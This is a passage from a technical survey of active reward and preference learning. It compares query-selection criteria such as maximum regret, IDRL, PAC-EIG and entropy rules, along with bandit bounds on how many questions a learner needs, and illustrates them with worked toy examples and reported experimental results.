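*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) adapts worst-case regret to robots whose users compare whole paths. A path's cost is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other vehicles, and the robot has to learn the user's weights. The paper defines regret as a ratio of costs. Suppose P is the best path under one set of weights and Q is the best under another. The regret of P is its cost divided by Q's, both calculated with Q's weights. If P costs 30 and Q costs 10 under those weights, the regret is 3.

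The robot calculates this ratio in both directions and adds the two results. It then multiplies the sum by the posterior probability of each set of weights, so that a pair scores low if either path is best only under weights the answers have made unlikely. It shows the user the pair of paths with the highest score, which are both plausible choices but would each be a serious mistake if the other were right.

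After the last answer, the robot averages the weights over its posterior and takes the best path for that average. It uses large potential regret to choose questions and an average to choose the path, the reverse of what Wang and Boutilier did. Its final choice therefore has no worst-case guarantee.

Finding the best pair exactly is a non-convex problem, so a search can get stuck on a pair that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wilde and colleagues instead sampled sets of weights, computed the best path for each, and compared all the pairs. In the driving tests, they used 200 sets of weights, giving 40,000 pairs.

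They compared this method with choosing queries to reduce entropy over the weights. They ran three simulations and repeated the two driving tests 200 times each, with ten questions per run:

| Task | Cost of the learned path | Mean probability of a correct answer, regret against entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | About equal overall; regret learned faster between questions 2 and 8 | 0.94 against 0.84 |
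| Driving, more features | Regret close to optimal by question 8; entropy's median error still about 5% at question 10 | 0.96 against 0.92 |
| Navigation, 19 weights | Regret close to optimal in nearly all runs after 5 questions; entropy's mean error still about 15% at question 8 | 0.99 for both |

On the simple driving task, the entropy method estimated the weights more accurately but did not find a better path. On the navigation task, both methods estimated the weights equally poorly, yet the regret method soon found good paths. These results support asking only about what affects the decision. The navigation result is less surprising, however, given that the robot had only 5 to 32 candidate paths, since five error-free yes-or-no answers can distinguish 32 possibilities.

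The regret method's questions were easier to answer on the driving tasks because the two paths in each question tend to differ greatly in cost. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the simulated users made fewer mistakes when the difference was larger. Real people might find it harder to compare two very different paths, and the paper leaves a user study for future work.

### Planning the questions together with the recommendation

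The methods described so far choose one question at a time. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) choose a whole questionnaire together with the recommendation that would follow each possible set of answers. They assume the answers will be as unhelpful as possible and choose the questions that give the best guarantee under that assumption. A fixed questionnaire suits paper surveys, or studies in which everyone has to answer the same questions. When later questions can depend on earlier answers, they recalculate the plan after each answer.

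Their example is an agency that allocates housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. Its managers may find it hard to put numbers on fairness and efficiency, but they can compare the simulated results of two policies. *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2020), by Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu, applies a similar approach to kidney allocation. The committee rates individual policies, and the system chooses which policies to ask about to minimise the worst-case regret of its final recommendation. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes a trial in which online participants compared policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients. The algorithm in that trial maximised worst-case utility instead of minimising worst-case regret.

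The choice of criterion affects which questions are worth asking. Vayanos and colleagues prove that if the system can recommend any mixture of the available options, asking questions never improves the worst-case utility. For example, suppose one housing policy is perfectly fair and another perfectly efficient, and the agency's weights on fairness and efficiency add up to 1. An even mixture of the two policies is worth 0.5 whatever the weights are. No question can raise that guarantee, because the agency might care about both equally. Under minimax regret, however, asking which policy the agency prefers is useful. The even mixture could be 0.5 worse than the best policy, but once the agency states its preference, the system can recommend that policy with no regret.

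Planning everything together takes a lot of computation. Vayanos and colleagues prove that computing the guarantee for a given list of questions is NP-hard even with only two options to recommend, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The number of possible sets of answers also doubles with each yes-or-no question. Their algorithm starts with a few sets of answers and adds the most damaging ones it finds, much as Regan and Boutilier add constraints.

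*High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (Liao, Lall and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of questions by assuming that people care about only a few attributes. Its system helps a user choose from a large database, such as a list of cars or houses. It shows pairs of items with at most seven attributes at a time, and the user can reply that none of these attributes matters. Once it has found the attributes that matter, it uses further comparisons to learn their relative weights. With 100 attributes, of which two to five mattered, it found the simulated user's favourite item in 29 to 42 questions, while an older regret-minimising method needed about 1,100.

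A survey of 30 people gave the assumption some support, as more than 80% considered at most five attributes. The same 30 people also tried the system on a database of cars. Eighteen preferred its recommendation, eight preferred the one from a method that made them choose the relevant attributes first, and four saw little difference. But the system is guaranteed to find the user's favourite item only if the user cares about at most five attributes and answers without error.

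### How much the guarantee is worth

Minimax regret gives an unlikely reward function as much influence as a likely one. In the food example, suppose 99 people in 100 value the apple at 2 points and one values it at 10. Without asking, the robot takes the apple route, because that route's maximum regret is 3 and the corn route's is 5. But the apple route's average regret is 2.97 points per person and the corn route's is 0.05, so a learner with an accurate prior would take the corn route.

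Separate bounds on each reward make this problem worse, because the adversary can combine extreme values that no real person holds together. The guarantee can be much weaker than the learner's actual performance. In the auction test, Wang and Boutilier found that true regret was close to zero after 20 queries, while the guarantee was still slightly below 0.1. A learner that waits for a tight guarantee will therefore often keep asking after it has found a good policy. The extra queries may be worthwhile when allocating housing or kidneys, but are harder to justify when choosing a route for a robot.

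Mistaken answers are a more serious threat because, in the basic method, each answer permanently removes reward functions from C. If someone says by mistake that the apple is worth at least 6, the robot concludes that the apple route has no regret, even if the apple is really worth 2. Vayanos and colleagues allow for this by treating each answer as accurate only to within some margin and limiting the total of these margins over the questionnaire. A higher limit makes the method less likely to exclude the person's true preferences, but each answer then rules out less. One option they suggest is setting the limit to cover the person's errors with a chosen probability. The guarantee then depends on a probability model of how people answer, though it still needs no prior over what they want.

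The guarantee also covers only the policies the learner compared. Zilberstein and colleagues give this as a reason to learn a reusable utility function instead. In Wilde and colleagues' navigation task, success on one trip did not predict success on another.

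## Choosing questions by information about the best policy

Expected value of information and minimax regret both score a query by its effect on the return. Information gain instead measures how much uncertainty the query removes, so a learner using it may ask about things that don't affect its choice of policy. One remedy is to measure uncertainty about the choice itself, as Lindner and colleagues do in Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL).

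The most direct method would choose the query with the highest information gain about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues rejected it for two reasons. The learner would have to keep a probability for every possible policy, and there are usually far too many. The criterion also ignores how much the policies differ in return. Suppose a robot must make two separate choices on one trip. In the first, the options differ by 0.01 points and either is equally likely to be better. In the second, one option is better by 10 points, and the robot is 90% sure which. Settling the first choice gives 1 bit of information about the best policy but raises the expected return by only 0.005 points, while settling the second gives 0.47 bits and raises the expected return by 1 point.

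### How the method selects a query

IDRL avoids both problems by working with a short list of policies and measuring uncertainty about their returns. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw candidate policies. The learner samples a reward function from the posterior and computes a policy that is best, or nearly best, under it. It repeats this until it has a small set, usually five.
2. Pick two rivals. Among all pairs of candidates, the learner selects the two policies π₁ and π₂ for which the difference G(π₁) − G(π₂) has the highest entropy.
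3. Pick a query. The learner selects the query whose answer gives the most information about that difference.
4. Ask the query and update the posterior.

When the budget runs out, the learner computes its policy from the average reward function, as most methods do.

The first step is known as Thompson sampling, after the statistician William Thompson, who proposed the idea in 1933. Each draw picks a policy with roughly the probability that it is best. The set can miss a strong candidate. With five draws, a policy that has a 10% chance of being best is left out 59% of the time. Drawing a new set after each answer gives such a policy more chances to be included.

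The third step concerns only the difference between the two returns, so the robot in the food puzzle would not ask about the cherry.

### One selection by hand

Entropies are hard to compute in general, but they are easy to compute when the learner models the reward as a Gaussian process. This model gives each state's reward a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and lets the rewards of similar states be correlated. The difference in return is a weighted sum of rewards, so it is also Gaussian, and its entropy depends only on its variance. The second step then becomes finding the pair with the largest variance, and the third becomes finding the query that will leave the smallest variance. The learner can calculate the remaining variance before asking because it doesn't depend on the person's answer.

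Let v(s) be the difference in how often the two policies visit state s. If the learner treats the rewards of different states as independent, the variance of the difference in return is:

Var[G(π₁) − G(π₂)] = Σ v(s)² · Var[r(s)]

Suppose the apple route now collects the cherry and two apples, the corn route collects the cherry and one corn, and there is no discounting.

| State | Visits, apple route | Visits, corn route | v | Variance of reward | Share of variance of difference |
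|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Apple | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Corn | 0 | 1 | −1 | 9 | 9 |

The variance of the difference is 25. If the person rates foods without error, a question about the cherry leaves it at 25, a question about the corn reduces it to 16, and a question about the apple reduces it to 9. The learner therefore asks about the apple. The three questions provide 0, 0.32 and 0.74 bits of information, respectively. A learner that chose questions to reduce its uncertainty about the reward function would ask them in the opposite order, starting with the cherry.

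The second step matters only when there are more than two candidates. Suppose Thompson sampling also produces a third route, which collects two apples and the corn but misses the cherry. The difference between its return and the apple route's has a variance of 109, and the difference between its return and the corn route's has a variance of 116. The learner now compares the third route with the corn route and asks about the cherry, which cuts the variance from 116 to 16.

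The same calculation works for any query whose answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus random error, such as a rating of a whole clip of behaviour. Lindner and colleagues also treat a yes-or-no comparison as a very noisy measurement of the difference between two rewards. They show that the resulting rule closely resembles an algorithm from bandit theory.

When there are two policies and the learner's beliefs are bell curves, IDRL's third step picks the same query as one-step EVOI. An answer that removes more variance can move the learner's estimate of the difference between the policies further, which makes a beneficial switch more likely. If the apple and corn routes look equally good beforehand, the EVOI is 1.6 points for the apple question and 1.2 for the corn question.

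The two criteria can disagree about whether a question is worth asking. If the apple route is ahead by an average of 15 points, or three standard deviations, no rating is likely to change the decision, and every question has an EVOI close to zero. But the variance is still 25, so the apple question gives 0.74 bits. IDRL depends on Thompson sampling to avoid such questions. The corn route would be best in only about 0.1% of the sampled reward functions, so it would rarely become a candidate.

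### Results with simulated robots

Lindner and colleagues compared IDRL with random queries, with queries chosen to maximise information gain about the reward, and, for ratings, with expected improvement, a method for finding the highest-rated outcome. Simulated people answered the queries according to a hidden reward function.

A small test called Junction shows why looking for high rewards can mislead. A path splits into two branches, and once the agent enters a branch, it moves back and forth at random. One branch gives a reward of 0.8 in every state. The other reaches 0.91 at its best state but averages only about 0.62. The agent needs to compare averages, so finding the best single state doesn't help. IDRL found better policies with fewer queries in Junction and two other small environments, although its estimates of reward across all states were usually less accurate than the other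 methods'.

The largest gains came in a corridor of 13 cells, where a robot had to move to a goal cell and stop. The learner asked for ratings of short clips of movement, and its reward model had 39 unknown weights, three for each cell. The table gives the regret after 20 queries for two robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant".

| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
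| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, 20 updates of the candidates | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, 4 updates | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, 2 updates | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, 1 update | 7.6 | 12 |

The other methods' questions were spread over the whole corridor. IDRL's first questions were about clips near the robot's starting position, and later ones covered other areas as the robot began to move under the learned policy. Keeping the candidates up to date accounted for much of the gain but took more computation. However, Lindner and colleagues designed the corridor because a Gaussian process learned the standard movement tasks too easily. The corridor also suits their method, since finding a good policy requires little information about the cells beyond the goal.

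In a driving task, IDRL was only slightly better than choosing queries by information gain about the reward. The reward depended on four features: the car's position in its lane, speed, heading and distance from another car. Most drives probably involve all four, which would leave few features that a learner could ignore. The researchers also tested the maximum-regret method of Wilde and colleagues, which did worse than originally reported. They could not investigate the discrepancy in detail because the original code was not public.

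In a larger test, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and used eight standard movement tasks. They trained the network on comparisons of clips, then treated its last layer as a linear model with Gaussian uncertainty, so the same variance calculations applied. After 1,400 comparisons, IDRL had the best average score over the eight tasks. It was clearly ahead in Hopper, a one-legged robot, and about level in Walker2d, a two-legged one. It did worse than random selection in HalfCheetah, a running robot. That was the only task on which the researchers had tuned their settings, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the result.

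Part of IDRL's average gain may come from having a wider choice of clips. It could ask about clips from its candidate policies as well as its current one, while the other methods could use only the current policy's clips. Removing this advantage usually lowered IDRL's score, but raised it in one task. The results for individual tasks are also uncertain because each task had only five runs.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later found a similar mismatch, in which queries that seem informative about the overall reward may do little to improve the policy. Its method matches the queries to the agent's policy and also changes how the agent reuses past experience. The method needed less feedback than earlier ones, but this improvement reflects both changes together.

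### Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

A learner can also query a person by choosing a starting state and watching what they do from there. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from such demonstrations. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses information gain to choose the starting state, and the person then demonstrates either a single action or a longer sequence of actions.

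Their model of the person has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The person picks better actions more often, but not always:

P(person picks a in s) = exp(β · Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q*(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. The goal is a probably approximately correct (PAC) policy, meaning one whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, for example, there must be at least a 90% posterior probability that the policy's regret is below 0.1 points.

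The criterion, PAC-EIG, measures information about individual mistakes. For every state s and alternative action a, the learner considers how much better a would be than its own choice π(s), assuming that it acts optimally afterwards:

Immediate regret = the larger of 0 and Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))

It then sorts this regret into three categories:

- "Correct" if the regret is zero.
- "Approximately correct" if it is above zero but below (1 − γ)ε.
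- "Not correct" if it is (1 − γ)ε or more.

PAC-EIG selects the starting state whose demonstration gives the most information about these categories, taken over all states and actions together.

Information gain about the policy's total regret can miss an obvious mistake, although it seems simpler to use. Suppose a robot can take a safe action worth 0 or one of two risky actions. One risky action is worth +50 and the other −100, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Each is worth −25 on average, so the robot takes the safe action. Its regret is certain to be 50, so it has nothing to learn about the total, even though a demonstration could show it how to earn 50 points. Comparing the safe action with each risky action separately reveals the uncertainty, because each risky action has an even chance of being better.

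### Why an unreliable policy leaves something to ask

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG always has a useful question until it finds a reliable policy. The argument has four steps.

First, if a policy's total regret is at least ε, its immediate loss must be at least (1 − γ)ε in some state. Total regret is the discounted sum of these losses, and the discount weights add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). If every loss were smaller than (1 − γ)ε, the total would be smaller than ε.

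Second, at least one state must have a reasonable chance of containing such a mistake. If no policy is reliable yet, the learner's policy loses at least ε with probability more than δ. Where the mistake occurs may depend on the true reward, but there are only |S| states, so at least one of them must contain a mistake with probability at least δ/|S|.

Third, watching the person in that state is informative. During learning, the learner uses the policy that picks the action most likely to be optimal in each state. With |A| actions available, that action has at least a 1/|A| chance of being optimal. If it is optimal, the person will pick it at least as often as any alternative, but if some alternative is better by (1 − γ)ε, the person will pick that alternative at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often as the learner's action. The person behaves differently in the two cases, so a demonstration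 helps to distinguish them.

Fourth, the learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about the categories and removes at least a minimum amount with each demonstration, on average. It must therefore reach a reliable policy eventually. The expected number of demonstrations is at most:

4 · ln 3 · |A|³ · (|A| − 1)⁴ · |S|² / (δ · [1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε)]²)

The bound grows with the square of the number of states and roughly the seventh power of the number of actions. Halving δ doubles it, and when ε is small, halving ε roughly quadruples it. It falls as the person becomes more reliable and rises without limit as β approaches zero, where the person acts at random.

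The bound is far too loose for planning a study. For a grid of 100 states and five actions, with β = 4, γ = 0.9, and ε and δ both 0.1, it comes to about nine trillion demonstrations. In an experiment with these values, a variant of the method needed about 50. The theorem is more useful as a guarantee that the learner won't get stuck. Earlier guarantees for this kind of learning assumed a person who never makes mistakes, so that seeing one action in each state is enough.

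### Two starting states or many

Bajgar and colleagues tested their method in simulated grids, with 16 random versions of each type. They compared it with Reward-EIG, which maximises information about the reward function. They also tested a variant of PAC-EIG that multiplies each immediate regret by how often the learner's current policy expects to visit the state. These weighted regrets sum over all states to the policy's total regret. A wrong turn counts in the state where the robot makes it, even if the missed reward is elsewhere.

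The first comparison used a grid of 100 states with a random reward in each and only two possible starting states. The person demonstrated one action at a time. By the 50th demonstration, weighted PAC-EIG had no regret and had met the PAC condition with ε and δ both 0.1. Reward-EIG had higher regret, both actual and under its own posterior. Unweighted PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG, which suggests that the improvement came from the weighting. In the journal version, Bajgar and colleagues credited this result to PAC-EIG without mentioning the weighting and gave a different bound, but they changed both in their revision.

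In the second comparison, the robot could start anywhere on a grid of 64 states. The methods that targeted regret and the one that targeted the reward now did about equally well, both at finding a good policy and at learning the reward.

Asking only decision-relevant questions therefore seems to help when much of the reward cannot affect what the learner does. With two starting states, a good policy never visits large parts of the grid, so mistakes there don't matter. If the robot can start anywhere, it needs to know how to act everywhere, so learning the reward and learning the policy require much the same questions. The large gain in the corridor and the small one in the driving task fit this pattern. Even PAC-EIG, whose definition refers to the policy's mistakes, gained nothing on the first grid until the researchers specified which mistakes the robot was likely to make. But these grids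 are small and the demonstrations are simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gain would be with real people.

An older method, ActiveVaR, introduced in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), did almost as well in several of these comparisons. It requests a demonstration in the state from which the current policy has the highest regret at a chosen percentile, such as the 95th. ActiveVaR roughly matched both information-based methods on the grid of 64 states, but did worse than the weighted version when there were only two starting states.

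One weakness of ActiveVaR is that its score for a state can include losses from later mistakes. Suppose a robot makes two choices in a row, each between an unknown good option and an unknown bad one. The first is worth +2 or −2 and the second +10 or −10, with γ = 0.9. Starting from the first choice, the robot could lose up to 22 points, because the total includes the second choice. Starting from the second, it could lose up to 20. ActiveVaR therefore selects the first choice for a demonstration. If the robot is equally likely to start at either choice, its expected regret is 10.5 points. An error-free demonstration of the first choice reduces this to 9.5, whereas a demonstration of the second would reduce it to 1.

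### Questions that would change the policy most

Some criteria come close to measuring decision relevance but can fail badly. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering et al., 2014) used a person's ratings to teach a robot to grasp objects. It chose which attempts to show the person by applying standard rules for finding the maximum of an unknown function. These rules don't take the policy into account, so *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer et al., 2015) proposed asking for the rating that would change the policy most.

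Under the expected policy divergence criterion, the learner simulates a rating for each attempt that the person could rate, updates its reward model, and then updates its policy. It compares the resulting policy with the one it would have reached without the rating, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It requests a rating only if the average divergence exceeds a threshold, so it skips ratings that would improve the reward model but leave the policy unchanged.

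In a simulated task where a five-joint arm had to reach a target, this criterion needed fewer ratings than the best standard rule to achieve about the same reward. The standard rule kept refining the reward model after the policy had settled.

However, a large change in the policy isn't necessarily an improvement. Suppose two routes to the same place have almost equal returns but differ at every step. A rating that puts the other route ahead by 0.01 points changes every step and gains almost nothing. Another rating might change a single step and keep the robot out of a pit. The criterion would favour the first rating.

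Lindner and colleagues measured the change by counting the states in which the two policies differ, and found that IDRL achieved lower regret in their small environments. Their version used a shortcut suggested by Daniel and colleagues, which calculates the change only for a high rating. This can miss useful questions. If the robot already plans to collect the apple, a high rating won't change its route, but a low one might. The shortcut may therefore partly explain the poor results. Even with it, the method was too slow for the corridor, and the full calculation would have been slower still.

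### Questions the person might answer in many ways

Another rule is to query the person where the learner is least able to predict their actions. Kweon, Hwang and Park used this rule in 2023 to request whole demonstrations, summing the entropy of the person's predicted actions along each run. However, an action can be unpredictable simply because the person has no preference.

Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" in one corner, a state that the robot can never leave. All five actions have the same result there, so the model predicts that the person will choose among them at random. The entropy of that choice is 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions. In a state where the learner knows that one of two actions is clearly best, but not which one, the entropy is only about one bit. The entropy rule therefore selects the jail for a demonstration. The demonstration reveals nothing,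 so the entropy stays the same and the rule keeps selecting the jail. In all 16 versions of this grid, the learner found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations when it used PAC-EIG or Reward-EIG, but learned nothing useful with the entropy rule.

Information gain avoids this trap because it subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the learner knew the reward. If X is what the learner wants to know and Y is the answer:

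I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

In the jail, both terms are 2.32 bits, so the information gain is zero. The entropy rule uses only the first term. It also stalled after about 50 demonstrations on the 64-state grid, which had no jail. By then it was repeatedly querying states in which several actions were almost equally good.

Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed an earlier rule in 2009 that measures uncertainty about the probabilities of the person's actions. This avoids the problem with the jail, where every action is certain to have a probability of one fifth. But the rule can still select a state whose best action is already known. Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which one action is worth either 5 or 7 points and the other is worth 1. The first action is certainly better, but its exact value affects how often the person would choose the other by mistake, so the rule assigns this state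 a full bit of uncertainty. In a second state, each of two actions is worth 3 points with 90% probability and 2 otherwise. Here it is uncertain which action is better, but the rule assigns only 0.86 bits and so selects the first state.

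## Bandit theory on how many questions a decision needs

Bandit theory offers an estimate of how many questions a learner will need in total, while expected value of information, minimax regret and information gain only help it pick the next one. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, or arms, each of which gives a noisy reward when tried. In best-arm identification, the learner samples arms until it can name the one with the highest average reward, with an error probability of at most δ, and it doesn't need precise estimates of the others.

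### Gaps between the options

An arm's gap Δ is the difference between its average reward and the best arm's. Telling the two apart takes on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ² samples, because the random error in an average halves only when the number of samples quadruples. Chen, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly Optimal Sampling Algorithms for Combinatorial Pure Exploration*, credit Mannor and Tsitsiklis with proving in 2004 that the total must be at least of the order of:

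log(1/δ) · Σ 1/Δᵢ²

Suppose a robot has to find a person's favourite among ten foods from noisy ratings. The favourite is worth 1 point, the runner-up 0.9 and the other eight 0. Up to constants and a confidence factor, the top two foods need about 100 ratings each and the others about one each, or 208 in all. Rating every food as precisely as the top two would take 1,000. Greater confidence requires comparatively few extra ratings. Reducing δ, the allowed probability of choosing the wrong food, from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the confidence factor, log(1/δ), only from 3.0 to 5.3.

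Successive elimination is a standard way to make this saving without knowing the gaps. As *Accelerating Machine Learning Algorithms with Adaptive Sampling* (2023) describes it, the learner starts with every arm as a candidate and keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average. In each round it samples every remaining arm once and updates the intervals. It drops an arm when the top of its interval falls below the bottom of another's, and stops when one arm is left. The eight worthless foods would be dropped early, so most of the ratings would go to the top two.

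Elimination is quick to compute, but it tends to use more samples than methods that adjust their sampling after every observation, according to *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification* (2022). *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) presents one such method, which estimates the ideal share of samples for each arm and keeps its actual shares close to that estimate. As δ approaches zero, the method's sample count approaches the lowest possible.

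The sum of inverse squared gaps leaves out the cost of discovering how large the gaps are. Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, proved how much this adds when the errors are normally distributed. They group the arms by the size of their gaps, with each group covering a factor of two, and calculate the entropy of the groups' shares of the sum. The lowest possible sample count for a given problem is then, up to constant factors:

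(log(1/δ) + entropy) · Σ 1/Δᵢ²

In the food example, the runner-up accounts for 93% of the sum, so the entropy is only 0.26, compared with 3.0 for log(1/δ) at 95% confidence. If eight groups had equal shares, the entropy would be 2.1 and the total would rise by about 70%. A method that has to work on every problem may also need extra questions, and how many depends only on the smallest gap.

### When the learner cannot measure its choices directly

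A learner choosing a policy usually asks about single outcomes or other things rather than about the policies themselves. Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied problems of this kind in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*. In one of their examples, a bartender uses a tasting of affordable whiskies to decide which expensive one a customer would like best. This works because the same hidden tastes determine how much the customer likes both kinds.

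In the formal version, θ is a list of hidden weights. Each possible measurement x and each possible choice z is a list of known numbers of the same length. Measuring x gives x · θ plus an independent random error, and choosing z earns z · θ. Lindner and colleagues showed that reward learning fits this form when the states, actions and candidate policies are finite in number:

| Transductive linear bandit | Reward learning |
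|---|---|
| Hidden weights θ | The reward of each state |
| Measurement x | A query, as a weighted sum of rewards |
| Choice z | A policy's visitation frequencies |
| Value z · θ | The policy's return |

The vector for a rating of the apple has a 1 in the apple's position and zeros elsewhere. The vector for a comparison of the apple with the corn has +1 for one and −1 for the other. To fit yes-or-no answers into this form, Lindner and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the person picks A over B with probability (1 + r(A) − r(B))/2. If the learner records the answers as +1 and −1, their average is the difference in reward.

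Let λ(x) be the share of questions that the learner spends on measurement x. The difficulty of the problem is then:

ρ = min over λ of max over z ≠ z* of ‖z* − z‖² / [(z* − z) · θ]²

where ‖v‖² = vᵀ A(λ)⁻¹ v and A(λ) = Σ λ(x) · x xᵀ

Here z* holds the visitation frequencies of the best policy and z those of a rival. Their difference is zero for any state that both policies visit equally often, so that state's reward cancels out. A(λ) is the design matrix, which describes how much the questions reveal about each combination of rewards. If the errors have variance 1, the learner's estimate of the difference in return has variance ‖z* − z‖²/N after N questions.

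The denominator is the squared gap in return. To rule out a rival, the learner needs a typical error smaller than the gap, so N must exceed the numerator divided by the denominator. The formula takes the maximum over rivals because the learner must rule out every one, including the hardest, and the minimum over λ because the learner can choose how to divide its questions. Fiez and colleagues proved a lower bound for normally distributed errors of variance 1. If a method is right with probability 1 − δ whatever the true weights are, it needs at least ρ · log(1/(2.4δ)) questions on average.

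### Ten rewards, two of which matter

Suppose there are ten unknown rewards, and the learner can measure each one separately with an error variance of 1. It has to choose between two policies. The better one collects the first reward and the other collects the second, so their visit counts differ by +1 and −1 for those two rewards and by 0 for the other eight. Their returns differ by 0.5.

With separate measurements, the squared norm is the sum of each squared difference in visits divided by that reward's share of the questions.

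| Where the questions go | Squared norm | Divided by squared gap (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally to all ten rewards | 1/0.1 + 1/0.1 = 20 | 80 |
| Equally to the two that differ | 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4 | 16 |

Targeted questions therefore reduce the requirement fivefold. At 95% confidence, the confidence factor is about 2.1, so the lower bound is 34 questions with targeting and 170 without. A learner that could compare the first two rewards directly, with the same error variance, would need even fewer, since its requirement before applying the confidence factor would be 1/0.25 = 4. With 100 rewards instead of ten, targeting would reduce the requirement fiftyfold. If the policies differed by +1 or −1 in all ten rewards, targeting would not reduce the requirement, because the best plan would be to ask about all of them equally.

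A rival that is easy to rule out adds little to the number of questions needed. Suppose a third policy differs from the best by +1 and −1 in the third and fourth rewards, with a gap of 2. Ruling out only this policy would require 4/4 = 1, and the best division of questions between the two rivals gives a total of 17. The learner would ask 16 of every 17 questions about the first two rewards.

These divisions depend on the best policy and the gaps, which the learner doesn't know at the start. Fiez and colleagues' algorithm, RAGE, approaches the ideal division in rounds:

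1. Find the division of questions that minimises the largest variance among the differences between all remaining policies.
2. Ask enough questions in those proportions to estimate every difference to within the round's tolerance.
3. Discard each policy that another one clearly beats.
4. Halve the tolerance and repeat until one policy is left.

The number of questions is within logarithmic factors of the lower bound. Each round's estimates use only that round's answers, which is one source of inefficiency. A plan that fixes all its questions in advance can do much worse, because it can't concentrate on the policies that turn out to be close. Fiez and colleagues prove that on some problems any such plan needs about d times as many questions, where d is the number of hidden weights.

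The most useful question may also be about an option the learner would never choose. In a standard test problem, the best option is worth 2 points, and a second option is almost identical but contains a trace of another ingredient. A third option consists of that ingredient alone and is worth nothing. An efficient learner mostly measures the third option, because measuring the top two reveals little about the difference between them.

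Lindner and colleagues describe Information Directed Reward Learning as an adaptive version of RAGE. It chooses policies and queries in separate steps because solving both problems together would be infeasible in their setting.

### Whether to settle near-ties

Small gaps account for most of the questions needed. If the two policies in the example differed by 0.05 points instead of 0.5, targeted querying would need 1,600 questions instead of 16. Researchers disagree about whether resolving such a near-tie is worth that many questions.

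Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the informative comparisons. They study how to collect preference data for language models, where each prompt comes with two responses and the learner must predict which one people prefer. They want the learner to get every pair right, so each pair is a separate decision. Their formula therefore divides the variance of each pair's estimated reward difference by the square of that difference, whereas Fiez and colleagues compare the best choice with its rivals.

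Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each pair's difference in reward and queries the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. A pair whose interval is wide but entirely above zero needs no more queries, because the preferred response is already clear. Methods that choose pairs by interval width alone would keep querying it.

Suppose there are d separate pairs, one with a small difference ε and the rest with a difference of 1. Zhao and Jun prove that a method based on width alone needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

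They also tested the algorithm on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses. It predicted preferences more accurately than five other ways of choosing questions. When the resulting reward models picked the best of eight new responses, two larger reward models used as judges also favoured its picks, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

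Under the Bradley-Terry model, answers about near-ties also give more information about the size of the difference. This information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks A. With β = 1, p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a tie and 0.045 when A is three points better. Someone who picks A 95% of the time at a difference of three points would pick it 98% of the time at four, so the two cases are hard to tell apart from the answers. A learner that aims only to minimize regret could also use this by asking about near-tied pairs to learn weights that matter in its other choices.

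Settling a near-tie is harder to justify if the goal is low regret. If ε were 0.01 in Zhao and Jun's example, about 10,000 of the 10,100 answers would go to one pair, and getting that pair wrong would lose only 0.01 points. Lindner and colleagues targeted differences in return instead of the identity of the best policy partly for this reason.

Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model has to do more than identify the best response. A model might identify the best of three responses and still rank the other two wrongly, and a regret-based measure would miss the mistake. This concern is reasonable if later training uses the whole ranking. However, Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it, so it isn't clear that ranking near-ties correctly is worth the extra queries.

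### Accepting a choice that is good enough

Most of the conflict disappears if the learner looks for a choice within ε of the best rather than the best one. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) replaces the squared gap in the denominator with the larger of the squared gap and ε², so shrinking the gap below ε no longer raises the requirement. In the example with a gap of 0.05, accepting any policy within 0.25 points of the best would reduce the requirement from 1,600 to about 64. With a gap of 0.5, the same tolerance would leave the requirement unchanged.

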